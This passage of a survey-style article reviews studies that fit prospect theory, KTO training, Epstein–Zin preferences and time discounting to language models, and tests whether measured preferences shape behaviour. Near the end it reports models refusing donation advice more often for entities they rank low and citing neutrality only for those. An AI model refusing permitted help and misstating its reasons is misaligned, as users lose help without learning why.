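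The parameters are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues' choice rule in effect fixes choice sensitivity, κ, at 1 instead of estimating it separately. Their α therefore reflects both how the value curve bends and how consistently the model chooses, so two models with the same attitude to risk could receive different values of α.

None of these models could reason freely before choosing, as newer models often do. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason, but forbade them to calculate expected values. They wanted to imitate experiments in which people answer quickly and by intuition, and they acknowledge that the ban may artificially limit the models. The last two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence of what those models do when a user asks for a decision without such restrictions.

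### Replacing numbers with words

People often describe a risk as "likely" or "doubtful" without giving a number. Wang and colleagues first measured the probability each model assigned to 14 such expressions. They had the model choose between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with a chance described in words, and varied the stated probability until the model chose each option half the time. The models ranked the expressions in broadly the same order, but the exact probabilities differed.

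The researchers then replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with pairs of expressions that the model interpreted as roughly the same probabilities. For example, if a model interpreted "somewhat unlikely" as 32% and "highly likely" as 68%, the pair could stand for a 32% chance of one prize and a 68% chance of the other. Over four rounds, they varied which parts of the test used words, such as only the safer lottery or both.

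For most models α changed little, but λ and δ shifted more. Mistral's estimates fluctuated widely, and some models' estimates reached the limits of the search. Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were steadier but still changed. The fit got worse for Qwen2.5-7B and better for Qwen2.5-14B. An estimate of λ from numerical gambles may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's advice about a "likely" loss.

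It is less clear that the models' attitude to losses changed. The researchers measured the meaning of each expression with a single prize and no possible loss, but a model may read "likely" differently when it describes a loss. An agent may also avoid odds simply because they are vague, as people do with Ellsberg's urn, and if the formula has no term for this, the effect would appear in the estimates of λ or δ. People's readings of such words vary too, and the study has no human comparison group.

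### How the theory can fit best without loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested newer models and let them reason as they normally would. In June 2026 they gave nine chatbots 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, in 30 separate runs per model. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12. A third of the gambles offered only gains, a third only losses, and a third could bring either a gain or a loss. Every gamble had even odds, so the study could not estimate probability weighting.

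In a comparison of several formulas, with a penalty for each extra parameter, a version of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. But the estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's study and the 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis of experiments on people.

These estimates of λ come with different values of α, so they are easier to compare by what they imply about a bet. The last column below shows the smallest win that would make up for an even chance of losing £5, calculated from each model's estimated parameters without probability weighting.

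| | λ | Win needed to accept a possible £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| People (1992 medians) | 2.25 | £12.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 |

Seven of the nine models needed a win only 2% to 13% larger than the loss to accept a gamble. Llama 4 Maverick's higher loss-aversion estimate is unreliable, because the same formula predicted its choices worse than a constant guess would have. It rarely gambled, whether the odds were good or bad.

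Prospect theory fitted best mainly because most models usually took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble. A risk-neutral formula misses this pattern because it predicts that they would choose each option half the time. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure option's and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

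A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) just above 1 improves the fit a great deal when a model chooses very consistently. For example, with λ = 1.05 and, for simplicity, α = 1, an even chance of winning or losing £10 is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.05 × 10 = −0.25. If the choice sensitivity κ is 10, the logit formula predicts that the model will accept only 8% of the time. If the possible win rises to £11, the value becomes +0.25 and the predicted acceptance rate rises to 92%. For someone with λ = 2.25, the possible win would have to reach £22.50 before the gamble was worth taking.

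A second experiment, with percentage moves in a share price, shows this most clearly. In three of its six data sets, the models made the same 1,350 choices. Prospect theory, with a λ of about 1.11, predicted all of them. The models refused all 184 gambles in which the possible gain equalled the possible loss, and these were the only choices the risk-neutral formula failed to predict. Marks and Vollberg warn against interpreting λ here, because any value slightly above 1 would predict the same refusals.

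A model that chose by expected value and avoided gambling when the options tied would behave the same way. The experiment can't rule this out, because whenever the possible gain was larger than the loss, it was at least 11% larger. A gamble with a gain 2% larger than the loss would separate the two explanations, because a model that was only breaking ties would accept it, while one with a λ of 1.11 would usually refuse.

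Marks and Vollberg also did not compare prospect theory with an ordinary concave utility function over total wealth, so their result does not show that prospect theory beats expected utility in general. The formula they call expected utility values a loss of x at −x^α, so it already measures outcomes from a reference point of zero and curves in opposite directions for gains and losses. It is therefore prospect theory with λ set to 1. For Kimi K2.5, letting λ vary raised R² only from 0.634 to 0.652.

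### Feelings about gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each question came in its own prompt, every model's ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened far more than the value curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. The models' exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with 0.88 for people.

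Gains also produced stronger ratings than equal losses in eight of the nine models, the reverse of loss aversion. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, this was true only above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 almost the highest possible rating, but rated losses of the same size only about halfway from zero to the lowest. An older model that had not been trained as a chatbot showed the same asymmetry, so the cause may be the training text, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. The researchers treat this as preliminary because that model answered an earlier version of the prompt.

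The researchers repeated the test on GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 with all the outcomes in one prompt. The ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98, and the stronger response to gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated each amount as a rating, rounded to a whole number, so that winning £12 scored 12 and losing £12 scored −12. The curve therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, so ratings from separate prompts shouldn't be treated as the model's fixed value function.

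This may also explain why the asymmetry in the models' ratings did not appear in their choices, since a choice, like the joint prompt, always presents at least two outcomes together. Even when the models could see their earlier ratings, a formula based on those ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than one based on the amounts of money.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

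Some developers use prospect theory to train language models rather than to describe how the models choose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label that marks each response as desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, rather than comparisons between responses.

For a response y to a prompt x, the method calculates

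r = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this response and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the original model. A positive r means that training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model now gives. Training then tries to raise the average of

v = λ_D·σ(c(r − z₀)) for a desirable response,
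v = λ_U·σ(c(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The constant c determines how soon the curve flattens, and its usual value is 0.1. With λ_D = 1, a desirable response has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 when r is 10 above it and 0.99 when r is 50 above it. Once a good response is far enough above the reference point, there is little to gain from making it even more likely.

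The KTO loss keeps the reference point and the flattening curve from prospect theory, but not much else. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. They left out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of responses a model might give. By default they set λ_D and λ_U, the weights on good and bad responses, to 1, which removes loss aversion. When the data contain equal numbers of good and bad responses, they generally recommend giving the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as the bad ones, though they suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

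KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of responses, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on a set of maths problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with Direct Preference Optimization. Removing the reference point lowered the KTO score by 4 points, and using a curve that bent the same way on both sides of that point lowered it by 11. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO as a starting point for making reasoning models more factual.

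These results show that the shape of the curve matters for training, but not necessarily because it matches human psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the curve limits the effect of labelling mistakes. Where the curve is flat, an example has almost no effect on the weights, and a response that the model already handles correctly will often fall there if a rater has mislabelled it.

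In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added probability weighting to KTO and similar methods, but the distorted probabilities again belong to an imagined human judge. They assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's responses as they misjudge the odds of winning money, because measuring this directly would be impractical. Their method ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since an earlier version of the model. Training on a fixed set of responses usually gives worse results than training on fresh ones, but the new method closed this gap in their instruction-following test.

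Training a model with KTO therefore does not make it choose by prospect theory. The gains and losses in the formula are changes in how likely a response is, not money or anything else the model might win or lose. The trained model's attitude to risk depends on which responses the raters approve. Suppose they approve whenever a chatbot advises someone to take the even bet of winning $150 or losing $100, and disapprove whenever it advises against it. KTO will train the chatbot to recommend a bet that a typical person would refuse, even if the developers set λ_U to 2.25.

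## Do Epstein–Zin preferences suit an agent that acts over time?

Most of the gambles so far have paid out at a single date. An agent that manages a budget or a long project also has to compare results that arrive at different dates, and the usual economic model for this is discounted expected utility. With constant relative risk aversion, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ βᵗ·c_t^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

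where β is the discount factor and c_t is consumption at date t, meaning whatever the agent uses up or enjoys then.

γ controls both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. With γ = 5, an even chance of 50 or 150 is worth only as much as a certain 59.28. If the agent instead consumes 50 this year and 150 next year, with no risk and no discounting, the sum has the same two terms, so this is as good as 59.28 in both years. The agent would therefore prefer a steady 60 a year, or 120 in total, to 50 and then 150, or 200 in total. Someone could be this cautious about gambles and dislike unevenness much less, but the formula can't represent those preferences.

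Economists measure the second attitude by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which describes how readily an agent shifts consumption between dates when the return on saving changes. In discounted expected utility, this elasticity always equals 1/γ. Suppose the return on saving exceeds the agent's discount rate by 5 percentage points. An agent with γ = 5 then plans to consume only 1% more next year than this year, while an agent with γ = 0.5 plans to consume 10% more.

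### The formula

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model in 1989 that separates the two attitudes. Lujan (2026), in *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences*, writes it as

V_t = [(1−β)c_t^(1−ρ) + β(E[V_(t+1)^(1−γ)])^((1−ρ)/(1−γ))]^(1/(1−ρ)),

where V_t is the value of the agent's whole future as seen from date t.

The formula is easier to read in two steps, which Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, call the certainty equivalent and the time aggregator. The agent does not yet know how good its position will be at the next date, so it replaces the possible values with their certainty equivalent:

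M = (E[V_(t+1)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

It then combines M with present consumption:

V_t = [(1−β)c_t^(1−ρ) + βM^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)).

Only γ appears in the first step, so it sets the agent's attitude to risk. In the second step, ρ sets the agent's attitude to uneven consumption over time, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/ρ. V is in units of consumption, so an agent that is sure to consume 100 at every date has a V of 100.

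With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the agent still values the even chance of 50 or 150 at 59.28. But it values 50 now and 150 later at 93.30 when β = 0.5, which gives the two dates equal weight.

If ρ = γ, the exponent (1−ρ)/(1−γ) equals 1. Raising both sides to the power 1−γ then gives

V_t^(1−γ) = (1−β)c_t^(1−γ) + βE[V_(t+1)^(1−γ)],

and substituting the same expression for V at each later date turns this into the discounted sum at the start of the section, apart from a constant factor. Discounted expected utility is therefore a special case.

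Logarithms replace the powers when ρ or γ is 1. When ρ = 1, the agent evaluates the logarithm of V using the exponential certainty equivalent from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, with θ = γ − 1.

Lujan's main example has γ = 10 and an elasticity of 1.5, whereas discounted expected utility with the same γ would require an elasticity of 0.1. Estimates for people are often lower than 1.5. Armstrong, Buescu and Dalby (2024), in *Optimal post-retirement investment under longevity risk in collective funds*, cite a meta-analysis whose mean estimate is 0.5, which corresponds to ρ = 2. They prefer to describe ρ as a measure of satiation (how quickly more consumption at one date stops being worth much), because how far an investor shifts consumption when interest rates change also depends on which investments are available.

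An engineer could write a program that chooses by the Epstein–Zin formula. Lujan's algorithm takes 13 milliseconds to find the best savings plan for an agent with uncertain income and no final date.

Without a final date, however, the formula always defines V_t in terms of V_(t+1) and may have no usable solution. If consumption grows by a constant factor G at each date without risk, V is positive and finite only if βG^(1−ρ) is below 1. With β = 0.98 and ρ = 0.5, growth above about 4% a period makes V infinite. With ρ = 2, V falls to zero if consumption shrinks by 2% or more a period. Montrucchio and Stanca prove more general conditions for risky growth and show that the formula has more than one solution in some economies with rare disasters. It can then be unclear which of two futures the agent prefers.

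### Paying for news that changes nothing

An Epstein–Zin agent may care when it learns the result of a lottery. For example, suppose it will consume 100 at date 0, 100 at date 1, and either 50 or 150 with equal probability at date 2. It can't save or borrow, so nothing it learns can change these amounts. Let β = 0.5, ρ = 0 and γ = 2, and let the value at date 2 equal consumption at date 2.

If the agent learns the result at date 1, its value at that date is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 after bad news and 125 after good news. With γ = 2, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 75 or 125 is 93.75. The agent's value at date 0 is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 93.75 = 96.875.

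If the agent learns the result only at date 2, then at date 1 it still faces an even chance of 50 or 150, which has a certainty equivalent of 75. Its value at date 1 is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 75 = 87.5, and its value at date 0 is 93.75.

Early news is better for this agent because discounting narrows the gap between the possible values before the agent applies its aversion to risk. The gap is 50 at date 1 and 100 at date 2. Twice the gap costs it four times as much here (25 instead of 6.25), and one extra date of discounting only halves that cost. Other parameters give different results:

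| ρ | γ | Value at date 0 if the agent learns at date 1 | Value at date 0 if it learns at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 96.875 | 93.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 92.31 | 92.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 96.55 | 100 |

In general, the agent prefers early news if γ is greater than ρ, prefers late news if γ is less than ρ, and has no preference if γ equals ρ.

The agent in the top row would give up as much as 6.25 of its consumption at date 0 to learn the result one date early. Measured by consumption alone, this is a dominated strategy, because the agent consumes less at date 0 and the same amount afterwards, whether it ends up with 50 or 150.

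One can defend the payment by counting when the news arrives as part of the outcome. Someone who would otherwise spend a year worrying about a medical result has a reason to pay to learn it now. But if any detail may count as part of the outcome, no strategy is dominated, and redescribing the Allais outcomes carries the same danger. For people, the unpleasantness of worry supports the redescription. A software agent that spends its user's money on useless news would need a different justification, such as that the user wants to know.

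People often want early news so that they can plan. That is a good reason to pay for it, but it doesn't support Epstein–Zin preferences in particular, because an expected-utility maximiser will also pay for news that improves its decisions.

Preferring late news is harder to defend. With ρ = 2 and γ = 0, the agent would pay up to 6.67 at date 0 to postpone the news and might refuse slightly useful information even if it were free. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to interpret behaviour with γ below ρ as rational and cautious, and they leave this case out of one of their main comparisons.

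The agent is still dynamically consistent, meaning it will want to carry out the plan it made at the start. A rise in V_1 after any piece of news raises V_0, so the action that looks best at date 1 after each piece of news is the one the agent would have chosen for that case at date 0. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) describes the standard way to find such plans, which is to solve the last period first and work backwards.

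An Epstein–Zin agent has this protection because it applies expected utility to the possible values at the next date. The naive agent with Allais preferences lacked it and paid twice to end up where it started.

### An Epstein–Zin fit with no time in it

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) made the one direct attempt to fit Epstein–Zin preferences to language models, in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to predict text, and two were versions of these trained to follow instructions. The other two were a model specialised in mathematics and a reasoning model.

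The first test was a 13-question survey that financial planners use to assess clients' risk tolerance. Under neutral prompts, all six models scored in the average range. The paper calls this risk-neutral, but an average score on a survey designed for people does not show that a model chooses by expected value. The scores also changed a lot when the prompt described a character. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 under neutral prompts, 44.6 as an aggressive investor and 15.9 as a cautious one.

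For the main test, the researchers generated pairs of lotteries. In one such pair, the first lottery gives a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200, and the second gives a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50. They fitted several formulas to each model's choices with a logit rule, then counted how often each formula predicted the model's choice in new pairs. The table shows the results for pairs with different expected values.

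| Model | Constant relative risk aversion | Epstein–Zin | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 69.6% | Epstein–Zin |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.8% | 93.9% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.1% | 73.7% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% | 69.4% | Constant relative risk aversion |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% | 69.4% | Constant relative risk aversion |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.2% | 31.2% | Expo-power utility (60.1%) |

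Epstein–Zin was the best formula for three of the six models. But every lottery paid out at once, so there was no later date for the model to care about. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers set present consumption to a tiny constant and treated the prizes as the next date's values. If ρ is below 1, this leaves

V ≈ β^(1/(1−ρ))·M,

where M is the lottery's certainty equivalent. Whatever β and ρ are, the lottery with the higher certainty equivalent gets the higher value. Apart from the effect of a small floor that the researchers added for numerical stability, the formula must therefore rank lotteries exactly as constant relative risk aversion does with the same γ. Its 93.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 55.8% for the simpler formula, cannot come from a preference about time.

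The parameter estimates support this. They come from a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumed range for each parameter and adjusts it to the data. The table gives the means and standard deviations before and after this adjustment for the three models that Epstein–Zin fitted best.

| Parameter | Assumed at the start | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
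| Risk aversion γ | 0.80 ± 0.60 | 0.91 ± 0.59 | 0.92 ± 0.57 | 3.53 ± 0.06 |
| Elasticity 1/ρ | 1.00 ± 0.50 | 1.06 ± 0.51 | 0.95 ± 0.45 | 1.74 ± 0.31 |
| Discount factor β | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.19 | 0.52 ± 0.22 | 0.999 ± 0.001 |
| Choice sensitivity κ | 1.60 ± 1.21 | 1.52 ± 1.04 | 2.14 ± 1.72 | 55.6 ± 0.9 |

For Llama-3.1-8B and the mathematics model, the data hardly changed any of the four parameters, not even γ. Here β only multiplies the value of every lottery by the same factor, so raising it makes the predicted choices more decisive, just as raising κ does. The β of almost 1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is therefore not evidence of extreme patience.

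A likely reason for the gap in accuracy is the scale of the utilities. With γ = 3.5, the utilities of $300 and $400 under the simpler formula differ by about one ten-millionth. The logit rule then predicts nearly even odds unless κ is in the millions, and the starting assumptions made even a κ of 6 very unlikely. The Epstein–Zin formula avoids this problem because it converts the result back to the scale of the prizes.

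Some of the fits clearly failed. The formula for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion includes constant relative risk aversion as a special case, yet it predicted 29.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's choices, compared with 74.9% for the special case. The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are also identical to two decimal places for six of the seven formulas, which suggests a copying error.

The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models fit standard utility functions better than base or reasoning models do. This conclusion depends on the same fits. The reasoning model also had to answer within 50 tokens, after examples that showed only a letter as the answer. At most, the lottery results are evidence that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was quite risk-averse. They give no information about ρ, β or the timing of news.

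The other half of the study, on changing a model's attitude to risk, is more convincing. Showing a model up to 40 choices generated by a target utility function did not help it choose the same way, but fine-tuning with Direct Preference Optimization did. The fine-tuned models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices between new pairs of lotteries. The true function would have matched 94% to almost 100%, because the targets' choices included some noise. With four lotteries to choose from, the models matched 71% to 94%.

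The effect carried over unevenly to a questionnaire about everyday risks. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to seek risk became noticeably more willing to take financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed less. None of the training targets was an Epstein–Zin function, so the study does not show whether such training could also set a model's attitude to time.

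### What choices between dates reveal

Other studies have measured time preferences without risk. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) compared how earlier language models and people chose between sooner and later payments, and tried different ways of prompting the models. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured time preferences more carefully in 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

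The model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Fish and colleagues varied the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and reversed the order of the options half the time. They found the annual interest rate that best explained all of a model's choices. At a rate of 5%, for example, the model should wait a year for $106 but not for $105.

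The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9% for GPT-5, 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A reliability score, which is 1 if a single rate explains every choice, was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reached 0.98 for GPT-5. When the researchers gave six of the models 36 different names for the user, differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in the fitted rates, and the names had no significant effect overall.

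A stable rate may reflect investment returns rather than patience. Most of the rates resemble the return on a savings account or a cautious investment. A model that calculates what the user could earn by investing the $100 will arrive at such a rate, however impatient it or the user is. In a separate test, the prompt stated the rate the user wanted, and all 15 models followed it at least 94% of the time, so they can apply a rate that isn't their own.

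The rate doesn't reveal ρ either. For an agent whose consumption grows steadily without risk, the return that makes waiting just worthwhile is about

−ln β + ρ × (growth rate of consumption).

A rate of 7% could come from an agent with 7% impatience and ρ = 0, or from one with 1% impatience and ρ = 3 that expects consumption to grow by 2% a year. Telling them apart would require a prompt that gives the user's consumption at each date.

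How the rate changes with the delay matters more for the theory, because β is constant in the Epstein–Zin formula. People often discount hyperbolically instead, valuing a sum x after D days at x/(1 + kD). With k = 0.013, someone prefers $100 today to $120 in 30 days, but prefers $120 in 395 days to $100 in 365. A year later, they will change their mind and take the $100. This reversal violates dynamic consistency, so firm evidence that a language model discounts hyperbolically would count against describing it with Epstein–Zin preferences.

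Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient when the delay was one month than when it was longer, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But Fish and colleagues point out that the model might be accounting for the inconvenience of waiting at all, which matters more when the gain from waiting is only a dollar or two.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) used a 27-question survey from research on people and estimated values of k for language models that were between an eighth and a third of the human value of about 0.013 a day. The models were therefore more patient than people, but much less patient than those in *EconEvals*. These values imply that $100 today is worth as much as $105 to $113 in 30 days, while the annual rates in *EconEvals* all imply less than $101. The two studies used different models and different sums,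 so neither result is necessarily wrong, but a discount rate from one survey is clearly a poor guide to the rate in another. Reasoning before answering made one model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then checked whether models take account of a deadline. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If the results have to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum can help. With such a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year option about half the time. It mostly chose by the options' position in the prompt, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed stable when the options swapped places. Of the 30 models tested, only some of the leading commercial ones, including the Claude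 models, GPT-5.4 and o3, made the sensible choice at least 95% of the time.

Ignoring a deadline is a more basic failure than having the wrong discount rate. Any formula for choice over time, including Epstein–Zin, gives no weight to a payment that arrives too late to count. If a model ignores the deadline, values of β or ρ fitted to its answers would not measure its preferences over time.

A simple probe of the activity in one layer of the Qwen model could tell short-term from long-term options with 99% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern of activity to an earlier layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though making the pattern stronger than that reduced output quality. So the model contains usable information about time, even though it made little use of it when choosing under a deadline.

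Prompts can shift time preferences too. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that favours the future and one that favours the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. That flexibility is useful in an assistant because users differ in how long they can wait. But an estimate of β from one prompt may then describe the character or user in that prompt more than the model.

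### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these studies varied risk, payment dates and the timing of news together, which a test of Epstein–Zin preferences requires. An experimenter could ask the same model three sets of questions:

| What varies | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at a single date | 80 now, or an even chance of 50 or 150 now | γ |
| Dates, without risk | 80 at both dates, or 50 now and 150 later | ρ and β |
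| Date of the news | An even chance of 50 or 150 at date 2: pay 5 now to learn the result at date 1? | Whether γ and ρ predict the answer |

The questions about news provide the real test of Epstein–Zin preferences, because the answers to the other questions have already fixed γ, ρ and β. If those answers imply β = 0.5, ρ = 0 and γ = 2, then in the earlier example with 100 at dates 0 and 1, the model should pay 5 for early news but not 7. If those answers imply that ρ and γ are both 2, it should pay nothing. Discounted expected utility predicts that a model never pays for useless news, whatever its attitude to risk.

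The prompt would have to state that the recipient must use each amount on the date it arrives, since otherwise early news could help with saving. It should also put a price on the news, because a model that is indifferent to free news may accept it anyway. The experimenter could add matching questions in which the news does help with a decision. Comparing the answers would show whether the model distinguishes useful news from useless news or has merely learned from its training text to favor information. To check dynamic consistency, the experimenter could ask for a plan at the start, then describe the news in a fresh conversation and see whether the model still makes the planned choice.

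The choice of model also matters. Many recent models choose almost exactly by expected value in simple gambles, which puts γ close to 0. If such a model also treats money at different dates as interchangeable apart from interest, ρ is close to 0 too, and both theories predict that it will ignore the timing of news. A model like Claude Opus 5, which Mikaelson and colleagues found to be cautious about large sums, would be a better candidate if it turned out to be much less averse to unevenness over time than to risk.

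## Do measured preferences predict what a model does elsewhere?

Most of the preferences described so far were measured by asking a model a question, usually a choice between A and B. A model might rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring any of them about, just as a judge at a dog show can rank fifty dogs without wanting to own one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only an evaluative ranking of this kind. A preference that motivates also affects behavior, so someone who prefers water to coffee will walk further to get water than to get coffee.

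The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* may describe only a model's answers. In that case, a model that ranks Japanese lives above American ones may never treat anyone differently because of it. But if the preferences behind those rates also motivate the model, they could affect its work even when nobody asks it to choose.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the outcomes as prizes. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were saving people of a given religion or nationality, saving animals of a given species, and enacting a policy. The researchers then used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for each model and type of outcome. On average, these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the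 fitting. Some of these choices were easy, such as whether to save 1,000 Buddhists or one, but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which involve no such counts.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. Each trial compared two texts by the same model on the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not know about the prizes, picked the better text or declared a tie.

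The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first version of the prompt, excluding ties.

| First version and second version | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome; low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
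| Appeal to try as hard as possible; no appeal | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer; "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome; no stated outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so better prizes had no detectable effect. They also had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal to try harder had a reliable effect in 25. The harmful outcomes included funding research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Models sometimes refused prompts with these outcomes, and the texts they did write were worse.

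The 28 separate results are weaker evidence than the pooled result. The judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, which left about 138 decided comparisons per combination. After the correction for running 28 tests, the better prize would have had to win roughly 63% of these for the result to count as an effect. The pooled interval is much narrower, and it makes an average win rate above 54% unlikely.

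The high and low prizes often differed in how many lives were saved as well as whose. DeepSeek's favourite outcomes included saving 1,000 Christians, and its least favourite included saving one. The experiment therefore tests only indirectly whether a bias between nationalities affects a model's work. But if models don't write better to save 1,000 people than to save one, a smaller difference in utility is unlikely to change their writing.

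### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had already found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They showed five unnamed frontier models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which of the two has the most positive impact on the world. In separate prompts, a user who had won $1,000 asked which of the two to donate to. The rankings from the two questions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

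This shows that the rankings are stable, but the two questions are almost the same. A model that could judge charities but had no preference for helping any of them would give the same advice.

The refusals are further removed from the original question. All five models refused more often to advise on donations when the options included entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They almost always said the choice was a personal decision when the question was about their favourites, but cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about the entities they ranked lowest. A user could therefore get less help with some donations without learning why. The preferences may not cause the refusals, however, because entities that a model ranks low may also be more controversial, and chatbots often avoid controversy.

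Slama and colleagues then tested whether models work better for entities they prefer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the user promised to donate a prize to a named entity if the answer was correct. Two models were more accurate when the entity ranked high, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the first two, the correlation was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. A correlation measures how closely accuracy follows the ranking, so with thousands of questions per entity, even a tiny difference in accuracy can produce a high one.

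On longer tasks that required web research or hacking, no model did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. Slama and colleagues caution that this test could have missed a small effect.

### General principles and particular cases

Economists call what people say they prefer their stated preferences, and what they choose their revealed preferences. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. They asked 23 general questions in ten wordings each, then described specific scenarios that called for a choice. Their measure of deviation is

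D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|.

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a D of 1, a complete reversal.

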